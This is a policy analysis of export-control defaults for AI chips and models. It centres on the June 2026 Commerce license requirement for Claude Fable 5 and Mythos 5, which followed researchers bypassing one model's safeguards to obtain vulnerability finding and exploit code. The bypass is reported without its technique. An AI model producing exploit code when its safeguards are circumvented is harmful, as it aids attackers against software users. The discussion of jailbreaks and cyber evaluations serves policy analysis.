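For more powerful chips, Mast's amendment would have required BIS to "deny all licenses". This group would have included any data center chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the threshold BIS uses, and chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia could have applied to sell the H200, which came out earlier, but not a new chip with a third of its processing performance. The amendment would have turned the presumption of denial for these chips into a ban like the MTCR's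 on production facilities, with no exception for a rare and compelling case.

The amendment would also have cancelled existing licenses and stopped BIS from issuing new ones until the Commerce Department had sent Congress an AI strategy. In that strategy, the department would have had to determine, among other things, whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. Much of the disagreement over the H200 is about this question. Sales might preserve US influence if they led Chinese companies to invest less in domestic chips, but they would only add to China's computing power if it developed its own chips just as fast either way.

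Mast paired these restrictions with looser rules for American companies' chip exports elsewhere. A US company that met security standards, kept most of its computing power in the United States and passed annual checks could send chips to its own data centers in most countries without a license. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given vetted buyers a similar advantage.

Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a useful vehicle for other legislation. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other export control bills to the final defense package. Scott was the last lawmaker whose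 approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

Congress had not yet passed the package. The act would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so during that time BIS could not move the B200 to case-by-case review with a rule like the one it issued for the H200. Faisal describes the H200 as a generation behind the chips the ban targets, which suggests BIS could keep licensing it.

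## The June 2026 license requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

BIS published its January 2026 policy on H200 chips, so exporters could read the default and the conditions for avoiding it. Five months later, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a private letter to their American developer, Anthropic. The letter was not based on a control list entry, since BIS was not enforcing 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights. The license requirement lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks Anthropic offered neither model to anyone.

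### The letter and the shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had automated filters that blocked requests for potentially harmful hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

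Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic "until further notice" to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person". That term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so Anthropic needed a license even for its own foreign employees in the United States.

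US citizens could still use both models under the letter. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, had 90 minutes to comply, so it disabled both models for every customer.

Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that a named export now needs a license. BIS can send the letter confidentially, and it takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

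The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. The tests are good reason to think that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they did not already have. They are weaker evidence of what the technique might have produced on harder targets, although Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

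### Release to a list of approved users

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued for two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he removed Mythos 5's license requirement for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the full requirement.

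Anthropic described the approved users as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. These organizations had never needed a license for their American staff, but the exemption let Anthropic turn on Mythos 5 for a whole organization without checking each employee's nationality.

A list like this suits a product such as Mythos 5, which already had a few known customers, but it could not have restored a public product such as Fable 5. Members also could not count on staying on it, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company seeking vetted status could have read the security standards it had to meet, whereas the public accounts of the June 26 letter describe no standard for joining the annex.

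OpenAI was also releasing a model to a limited group at the time. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with approved organizations. The government therefore seems to have obtained a similar list from OpenAI without requiring a license.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models and computing power to test them.

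Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 did not immediately return to all its earlier users. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones, even though none of them needed a license anymore.

### What default applied to an application

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military-intelligence users, such as Russia's GRU.

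Under the second provision, officials review applications "with a presumption of denial", according to BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. This includes applications that a company must file because BIS has sent it a letter. The provision covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and several countries under stricter US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

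Read literally, the presumption of denial would have applied to every application Anthropic filed under the letter. A request to let a Canadian hospital use Fable 5 would have faced the same presumption as a request for the GRU. It is unclear whether Lutnick intended this, because the published excerpts of the letter explain how to apply but set no review standard. If the requirement rested on the statute instead, it is also unclear which default officials would have used.

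The Harvard Law Review calls the citation of section 744.22 odd because Lutnick applied a provision about particular users in particular countries to foreigners everywhere. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would assist. Commerce could answer that a narrower requirement would be easy to evade, since a Russian officer can open an account from anywhere. That is a reasonable argument for requiring licenses worldwide, but it does not justify presuming denial once officials know the applicant is, for example, a Canadian hospital.

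No official seems to have decided an application under either standard. Anthropic's timeline mentions no such decision, and its customers regained access because Lutnick narrowed the requirement and then withdrew it, not because the company overcame the presumption.

### Why the license requirement worked as a ban

The MTCR's statement that export licenses are not bans holds only if exporters can realistically get them. Anthropic had very little chance of getting licenses for Fable 5's ordinary customers. It said the model had gone out to "hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million of them were foreign and only one in a thousand of those needed a separate application, Anthropic would have had to file 100,000 applications, more than three times as many as BIS processed for all exporters in 2025.

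Anthropic could have asked for one license covering a broad class of customers, but BIS's average processing time in 2025 was more than three times the length of the episode. The application rules were also a poor fit, because section 744.22 requires an exporter to submit everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and Anthropic would have had nothing to report for a typical Fable 5 customer.

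Anthropic also had no published criteria to meet. In a June 18 letter, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick what criteria Commerce would use to grant a license, restore public access or rescind the requirement, and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Without those answers, Anthropic had little reason to prepare an application, so it made sense to negotiate over the requirement itself.

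Customers in allied countries had even less influence over the outcome. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments there lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. It concludes that countries without a leading AI developer should seek guarantees of access and keep openly available models as a fallback.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

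Lutnick's authority over ordinary users depended on whether Anthropic "exports" a model when it answers a prompt. Under the regulations, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States. It also makes a "deemed export" if it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 receives only text, while the model's weights stay on the servers that run it.

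Harvard Law Review favors a narrow reading of "release", under which the recipient must learn something about the underlying technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable 5 customer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown notes that BIS's older opinions, which said remote computing was not an export, were still on the agency's website.

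Congress had seemed to share that understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not reach such use. The bill's passage supports that inference but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

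Harvard Law Review expects the government to base its argument on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, have copied abilities from its models this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, a company that supplies the answers is arguably transferring the technology.

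The regulations treat a similar problem in ordinary software differently. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule covers source code and not object code. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distilling a model should not make giving access to it one.

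The distillation argument also fits the events of June poorly. Distillation requires a very large number of queries, but Lutnick required a license before a foreign customer could submit even one. Officials had been alarmed by the bypass of safeguards, but a developer can copy a model's general abilities without bypassing them.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on the content of the answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. Working attack instructions might therefore count as technology, and Anthropic would plainly be releasing them to the customer who asked. But this argument would justify controlling only those answers, not help with a foreign customer's spreadsheet. To restrict all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not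 reliably separate the two. The legal question would then depend on the same disagreement about how serious the Amazon findings were.

Commerce's case for requiring a license was strongest for foreign Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, since giving a foreign person access to them is probably a release of technology. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 on June 26, four days before he lifted the restriction on the public, for which Commerce had a weaker case.

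BIS's November rule on rented chips mostly avoids this problem, because it applies to shipments of the chips themselves, which are undoubtedly exports.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Anthropic did not go to court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American company, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

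Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a judge would have little to vacate. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether model access is an export. It could dismiss the case as moot unless Legion persuades it that Commerce is likely to impose the same restriction again.

S&P Global (2026) reported on July 17 that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had defended the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Commerce could therefore impose the requirement alone, but a license under it would normally have involved other departments. That may be another reason Commerce restored access by changing the requirement.

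In June, the four House members had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether other available models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard.

Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on a risk evaluation and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, does such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but the government has not publicly explained why this gap justified a worldwide restriction.

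Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to a June 2 executive order under which developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. Anthropic had shown the government Fable 5 before releasing it, and Lutnick restricted the model three days after launch.

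## What the cases show about setting defaults for AI controls

Foreign customers regained access to Claude Fable 5 because the Commerce Department withdrew its letter, not because any of them overcame a presumption of denial. Many of the earlier cases ended in a similar way. When a government wanted to allow many exports, it usually changed the default instead of deciding on each application that the exporter had made a strong enough case.

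| Case | What triggers the default | Who can change it | How officials loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Shaheen cruise missile | Item | MTCR partners, by consensus | Measured range at sea level, which put the missile under the limit |
| US missiles and drones for allies | Item | The exporting government, for its own sales | Single approvals, mostly without published reasons |
| Unlisted goods for certain Indian and Pakistani organizations | Recipient | Commerce Department | Presumption of approval from March 2000 |
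| US help for foreign launchers and missiles | Item, recipient's membership and age of the program | President | More flexible review for trusted recipients |
| Large drones, 2020 | Item | President | Exception for every drone slower than 800 km/h |
| Large drones, 2025 | Item | State Department | Review as if they were fighter aircraft |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Item, destination, recipient's headquarters and running total | BIS | Non-enforcement, then repeal |
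| Nvidia H200 | Item and destination | BIS, unless Congress restricts it | New performance limits and certifications |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Two named models and any foreign recipient | Commerce secretary | A list of approved users, then withdrawal |

Under the MTCR's Guidelines, governments also presume denial for anything a buyer appears to want for delivering weapons of mass destruction. No government in these cases loosened that presumption, and BIS kept it when it relaxed its policy on slow drones. Exporters and friendly governments have more reason to press for changes to a default based on performance, because it also covers harmless buyers, while one based on a harmful use covers few buyers whom anyone wants to supply.

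### Five ways to loosen a default

The Guidelines provide only for single exceptions, so after a government approves one Category I sale, the next applicant faces the same presumption. The US license for a Predator B drone seems to have worked this way. The public never learned the reason for it, so other exporters could not tell what counts as a strong case.

In a class exception, officials declare the presumption of denial overcome for a whole group of items, as the United States did for slow drones in 2020. The items stay in Category I, but sellers don't have to prove anything to escape the presumption.

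Reclassification moves an item to a category with a different default. The United States asked its MTCR partners to do this for slow drones in 2018 but could not get consensus. In 2025 it got much the same result for its own exports by treating large drones like fighter aircraft. France and Britain had not needed to change the text either, because they measured range in a way that put the Black Shaheen under the limit.

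A government can also keep an item in its current category and make exceptions for trusted recipients. The 2025 missile memorandum, the AI Diffusion Rule's treatment of vetted buyers, and the list of organizations allowed to use Mythos 5 are examples. Such exceptions give other buyers a reason to improve their security only if those buyers can find out how to qualify. Of the three, only the AI Diffusion Rule came with published standards.

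BIS used a new technical limit for the H200. This method is the easiest to repeat, because BIS would only need to change two numbers to let through the next generation of chips.

Apart from the single exception, all these methods change the applicant's position before anyone applies. Governments also used most of them without asking anyone else. MTCR partners can change the 500 kg and 300 km limits only by consensus. That rule has helped keep the limits the same since 1987, but it has done less to preserve the restraint they were meant to ensure, and US practice on drones and launchers has changed a great deal.

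### What a default does when evidence is thin

A simple model shows when the default matters. In this model, a harmless export brings a benefit *B*, a harmful one causes a loss *L*, and a refusal brings neither. If *p* is the probability that the export is harmful, approving it is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average. Approval is therefore better than refusal only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

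If *B* is $10 million and *L* is $190 million (both invented figures), the break-even probability is 10/200, or 5 percent, so officials should approve the export if they think the risk is lower. If the possible loss were $9.99 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.1 percent.

Officials rarely know the risk exactly. At best they can give a range, which is wide if they know little about the buyer. The table still uses the 5 percent break-even point.

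| Officials' estimate of the risk | Presumption of approval | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 percent | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 2 to 10 percent | Approve | Could go either way | Refuse |
| 8 to 20 percent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The default changes the decision only in the middle row, where the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose officials receive 100 applications like that one. If 2 of the exports would be harmful, approving all 100 brings a net gain of $600 million, which a presumption of denial gives up. If 10 would be harmful, approving all 100 brings a net loss of $1 billion, which the presumption avoids.

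Officials cannot tell which of these situations they are in. A presumption of denial puts the risk of a mistake on exporters and harmless buyers, while a presumption of approval puts it on the people whom a harmful export would hurt.

The default also affects who tries to reduce the uncertainty. An exporter facing a refusal has a reason to pay for an audit of the buyer, which might narrow the estimate from 2–10 percent to 2–4 percent and win approval. If officials presume approval, they have to find the evidence against the buyer themselves.

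If there is an 80 percent chance that another country would sell the same item to the same buyer, a refusal prevents only a fifth of the expected loss. Officials should then count *L* as $38 million, which raises the break-even probability from 5 percent to about 21 percent. This is the sound part of Christopher Ford's argument for selling slow drones. It also makes a shared default valuable, because each government has more reason to keep refusing if the other suppliers refuse too.

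Officials using the model must choose their own values for *B* and *L*. Two US administrations gave Qatar different answers about the same drones under the same default, presumably because they valued relations with Qatar differently. In the H200 case, Brookings reports that the US government charges a fee of 25 percent of the sale price, which some commentators consider illegal. The fee gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, whatever the risk.

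### Arguments for and against different defaults

The best reason to presume denial for some AI exports is that officials cannot estimate very small risks. If the possible loss is $9.99 billion, they would need to distinguish a risk of 0.05 percent from one of 0.5 percent, usually with only paperwork and some intelligence. A presumption of denial lets them refuse without claiming to know that the buyer is dangerous, which should also make it easier to turn down a friendly government.

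Exporters usually know their customers better than officials do, so it makes sense to ask them for the evidence. But they also want the sale, so a government that relies on their evidence needs some way to check it. Nvidia, for example, judged the risk of diversion through two suspected smuggling fronts to be low.

The main argument against a presumption of denial is that people come to treat it as a ban. Companies stop applying, so officials never see the harmless cases they might have approved. Missile-related applications doubled after Commerce softened its policy on some Indian and Pakistani buyers, and BIS expected more applications under its H200 rule for the same reason.

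Refusals can also lead buyers to build their own substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems. After the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In the model, each new supplier reduces the loss that a refusal can prevent.

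On balance, the arguments support a presumption of denial where the possible loss is very large, nobody can reverse the transfer, and few other suppliers exist. They support it much less for goods that many countries sell in large numbers. A single chip's performance is a poor guide to whether any of these conditions holds.

### Fitting AI into the MTCR's categories

Regulators could treat chipmaking plants like missile factories, put frontier model weights and very large computing clusters in Category I, and leave lesser chips and models in Category II, but each part of this scheme has problems.

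Chipmaking plants are the closest match in AI to the production facilities whose export the MTCR bans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a plant can keep making them for many years. They worry about a country that joins an agreement, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. But the MTCR's ban has no exception for partners, so a literal copy would have stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, from building plants in Arizona.

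Frontier model weights fit Category I less well than they seem to. A government that approves the export of a Category I missile takes responsibility for keeping it to its stated use. Inspectors can check this partly by counting missiles, but they cannot count copies of a file, so a promise about use gives little protection once weights leave a secure site. The AI Diffusion Rule's security standards for sites that stored weights were a more suitable condition.

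Very large clusters are even harder to fit in because nobody exports a cluster as a single item. A buyer assembles one from chips that may arrive in many small orders, so officials need a running total of exports. The AI Diffusion Rule had one for each country in its middle group. A paper from Fudan University cites news reports that BIS was considering another rule in March 2026 that would base decisions on how much computing power a company wanted to buy. BIS withdrew the proposal before issuing it.

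Regulators and researchers also disagree about how many chips should trigger controls. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, while BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing applies above the equivalent of about 760. The draft would also prohibit training that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. On its assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to perform that many operations, and 760 would take about 15 days.

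Case-by-case review of all lesser chips and models would overwhelm the licensing system. Commerce could review Category II missile items individually because it received only about a thousand applications a year. A popular AI model can have hundreds of millions of users, so most lesser models would need a further tier with no license requirement.

### Moving thresholds and uncontrolled copies

The MTCR's limits became too strict for some items as ordinary surveillance drones grew large enough to exceed them. Ford wrote in New Paradigms Forum that even the wisest standards can become worse over time if they depend on "fixed technological parameters".

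A fixed limit on training operations would become too loose over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10<sup>26</sup> operations by using about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A fixed limit on the performance of individual chips would instead become too strict as more ordinary products exceeded it. Regulators may therefore have to lower the training limit while raising the chip limit.

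Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a panel of experts regularly revise training limits. The panel would use broad capability tests and adjust the limit when a new model matched an older one with less computing. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without waiting for Parliament to pass new legislation.

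Copying is a different problem because no threshold can bring back a file that people have already downloaded. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption by treating it as a munition. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the software, and the government largely dismantled the controls by 2000, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

Chinese developers now publish the weights of powerful models. In July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights. British and American government testers gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting recent software flaws. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. In a simulated company network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest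 closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

These results give some support to stricter controls on the best closed weights, because a foreign buyer could not have downloaded an equally capable model that July. They also suggest the benefit may not last. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap on cyber tasks is real but narrowing. A presumption of denial that continues after the gap closes would cost sales without keeping the capability from anyone.

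Remote access lets a company use chips or models it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its November 2026 rule was meant to align remote access protections with the controls on shipping chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that current controls on AI chips assume officials can verify how buyers use them, detect diversion through other countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

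### Producers outside an agreement

Few companies can supply the most advanced chipmaking technology, which should make a shared default easier to enforce. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that many steps in AI chip production depend on only one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. By comparison, each nuclear-related item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

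The same concentration gives each supplier country great influence. CEPA, a US think tank, criticizes the assumption that Washington can use semiconductors as a chokepoint, since companies in several countries make them. It discusses the MATCH Act, US legislation that would allow unilateral controls if countries reached no multilateral agreement within 150 days. By comparison, the Wassenaar Arrangement took almost three years to negotiate. A short deadline might pressure allies, but it would leave them little time to settle their own defaults.

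AI models are harder to control than chipmaking equipment because China is already a leading producer of models. It could join an agreement, as Scher and colleagues propose, or stay outside and supply buyers the United States refuses. China could also restrict its own models, and countries that use Chinese open models as protection against US controls would then have to rely on the versions they had already downloaded.

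### What published proposals say about defaults

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unusual in giving explicit default answers. It would stop countries from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they could do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would have to authorize transfers of AI hardware. The defaults depend on both the item and the recipient:

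- Sales of AI chips within or between member countries would have a presumption of approval.
- Sales of chipmaking equipment within or between member countries would have no such presumption. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to agree after assessing the risk that the recipient would divert the equipment or leave the agreement.
- Sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members would have a presumption of denial.

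An earlier version of the text, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same distinction between chips and the equipment for making them.

This arrangement is closer to the AI Diffusion Rule than to the MTCR, because membership matters more than performance. A member could buy chips fairly easily because inspectors would monitor how it used them, but they could not monitor a non-member's chips. The draft therefore has a better reason for favoring members than the AI Diffusion Rule had for favoring its allied group, since the rule did not explain how countries got into that group.

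The draft has the same ambiguity that Ford complained about in the MTCR. The article on transfers sets a presumption of denial for sales to non-members, but another article says only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. The commentary also describes these sales as not permitted. The article on transfers does not say what would overcome the presumption, so officials would probably treat it as a ban.

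Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that met international safeguards for frontier AI could buy large quantities of the most advanced chips. Unlike a presumption of denial, this rule would not let a buyer in an excluded country win approval with evidence about a particular order, though the country could qualify later by meeting the safeguards. Belfield thinks the restriction would be effective because chips become outdated quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

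Other proposals do not specify a default answer to license applications. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared list of countries subject to export controls, which would in effect require a license from an international authority. It warns that such an arrangement would be hard to protect against a country that later decided to break it. An outline by Al Ramiah and colleagues lists export controls and licensing among the ways to pause dangerous AI training.

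### Tiers of reporting and inspection

Tiers can also differ in what people must report and what inspectors may check. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which a member country may make only in small amounts for purposes such as research and protection. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it, and inspectors may visit a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes.

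These thresholds let inspectors concentrate on large producers without officials having to approve each sale. The convention combines reporting duties with trade restrictions. Members may not send Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the convention, and Schedule 3 exports to those countries require assurances about how the chemicals will be used.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements and concluded that inspection and monitoring powers had been vital to those on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons program that defectors later exposed. But inspections do not guarantee compliance, as Syria used chemical weapons even though it belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

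The MTCR shows the risk of reviewing exports carefully but seldom checking on them afterward. The US State Department almost never visited buyers of cruise missiles and drones after delivery, and most of the few visits it made revealed problems. A presumption of denial might have reduced the number of risky shipments, but it would not have revealed what buyers did with the items they still received.

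Scher and colleagues propose tiers for AI training based on the number of operations. Developers could do training runs of up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations without supervision. For runs between that level and 10<sup>24</sup>, they would have to report their code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal, apart from approved exceptions. The technical body could give medical and other safe projects in the middle tier a presumption of approval, while inspectors would still watch the work.

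Such a system depends on finding the computers. According to the draft's commentary, data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to locate, and those with 10,000 are probably relatively easy too. The same commentary describes the difficulty of finding sites with 1,000 chips as uncertain, and sites with fewer than 100 as likely to be hard to find. Inspections are therefore a better substitute for licensing at large sites than at small ones.

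Technology might eventually help with smaller sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in mechanisms that could show whether a buyer was following the terms of its license. A legitimate company in a country with a high risk of smuggling could use them to prove its compliance. Scher and colleagues expected chips that were secure enough to take another two to five years to develop, so governments cannot yet rely on them.

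Until then, a mixed system could use a strict default where later checks would come too late and lighter licensing where inspectors can see what happens. The table gives one possible version.

| AI item | Licensing default | Reporting and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking plants and equipment | No presumption for members of an agreement; denial presumed for others | Monitoring of production |
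| Unpublished frontier weights | Denial presumed unless the site meets a published security standard | Regular security audits |
| Chips for very large clusters | Depends on the recipient and the total at the site | Chip registry and site inspections |
| Smaller chip orders and lesser models | Approval presumed, or no license needed | Periodic sales reports for chips |

The third row needs the most administrative work, because officials would have to keep an accurate total for each site and find out who was renting its computing power. Without that information, they would have to go back to judging each order separately, and a buyer could stay below the limit by splitting its orders.

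### What helps a default last

The cases show where particular defaults had problems, and most of those problems suggest a remedy. But there are only nine cases, most of them American, so they cannot prove what makes a default last.

Officials need to publish the criteria for overcoming a presumption of denial. The MTCR's Guidelines do not define a "rare" occasion, and the US guidance of January 2025 that apparently defines it is secret. BIS came closer with the H200 when it published a detailed list of certifications, but it did not say what would justify refusing an exporter that met them all. For model weights, the criteria could include an independent security audit and a limit on who can copy the files.

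Governments also need to tell one another what they approve and why. MTCR partners notify each other of denials but, as Ford complained, have said little about any exceptions they make. The public learned the details of H200 approvals only because a congressional committee chairman used a legal power to release them. Scher and colleagues would require at least 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips, which would give other members a chance to object.

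An agreement should define its measurements before a dispute begins. The MTCR's partners went 15 years without a definition of "range", during which France and Britain agreed to supply a missile whose range they and the United States measured differently. AI measurements have similar uncertainties. A developer can add abilities to an old model through further training, so the draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for that training. A company can also spread its work across several sites, and BIS's November 2026 rule tries to address this by counting linked data centers together.

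Thresholds need scheduled reviews, with a rule for what happens if members disagree. MTCR partners discussed the US drone proposal for two years without settling it. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change an urgent threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A single council member could therefore restore the old limit. Letting the new limit stand until members agreed to reverse it would prevent this, though governments might be reluctant to give a technical body so much power.

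A licensing office must be able to handle the applications its rules require. Commerce required licenses for foreign users of Fable 5 but had no practical way to process the applications, so the requirement worked as a ban from the first day. A presumption of denial suits a few large transfers of model weights, but not millions of people asking a model questions.

It should also be harder to change the presumption than to update the threshold. In the MTCR, changing either requires consensus, so the drone limit stayed in place after many governments considered it outdated. Under current US rules, BIS can change both alone, as it did for the H200. The AI OVERWATCH Act would suspend that freedom for more powerful chips, but perhaps for only 18 months. A longer-lasting law could require a congressional vote to remove a presumption of denial, while letting BIS adjust the technical limits within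 a fixed range as chips improve.
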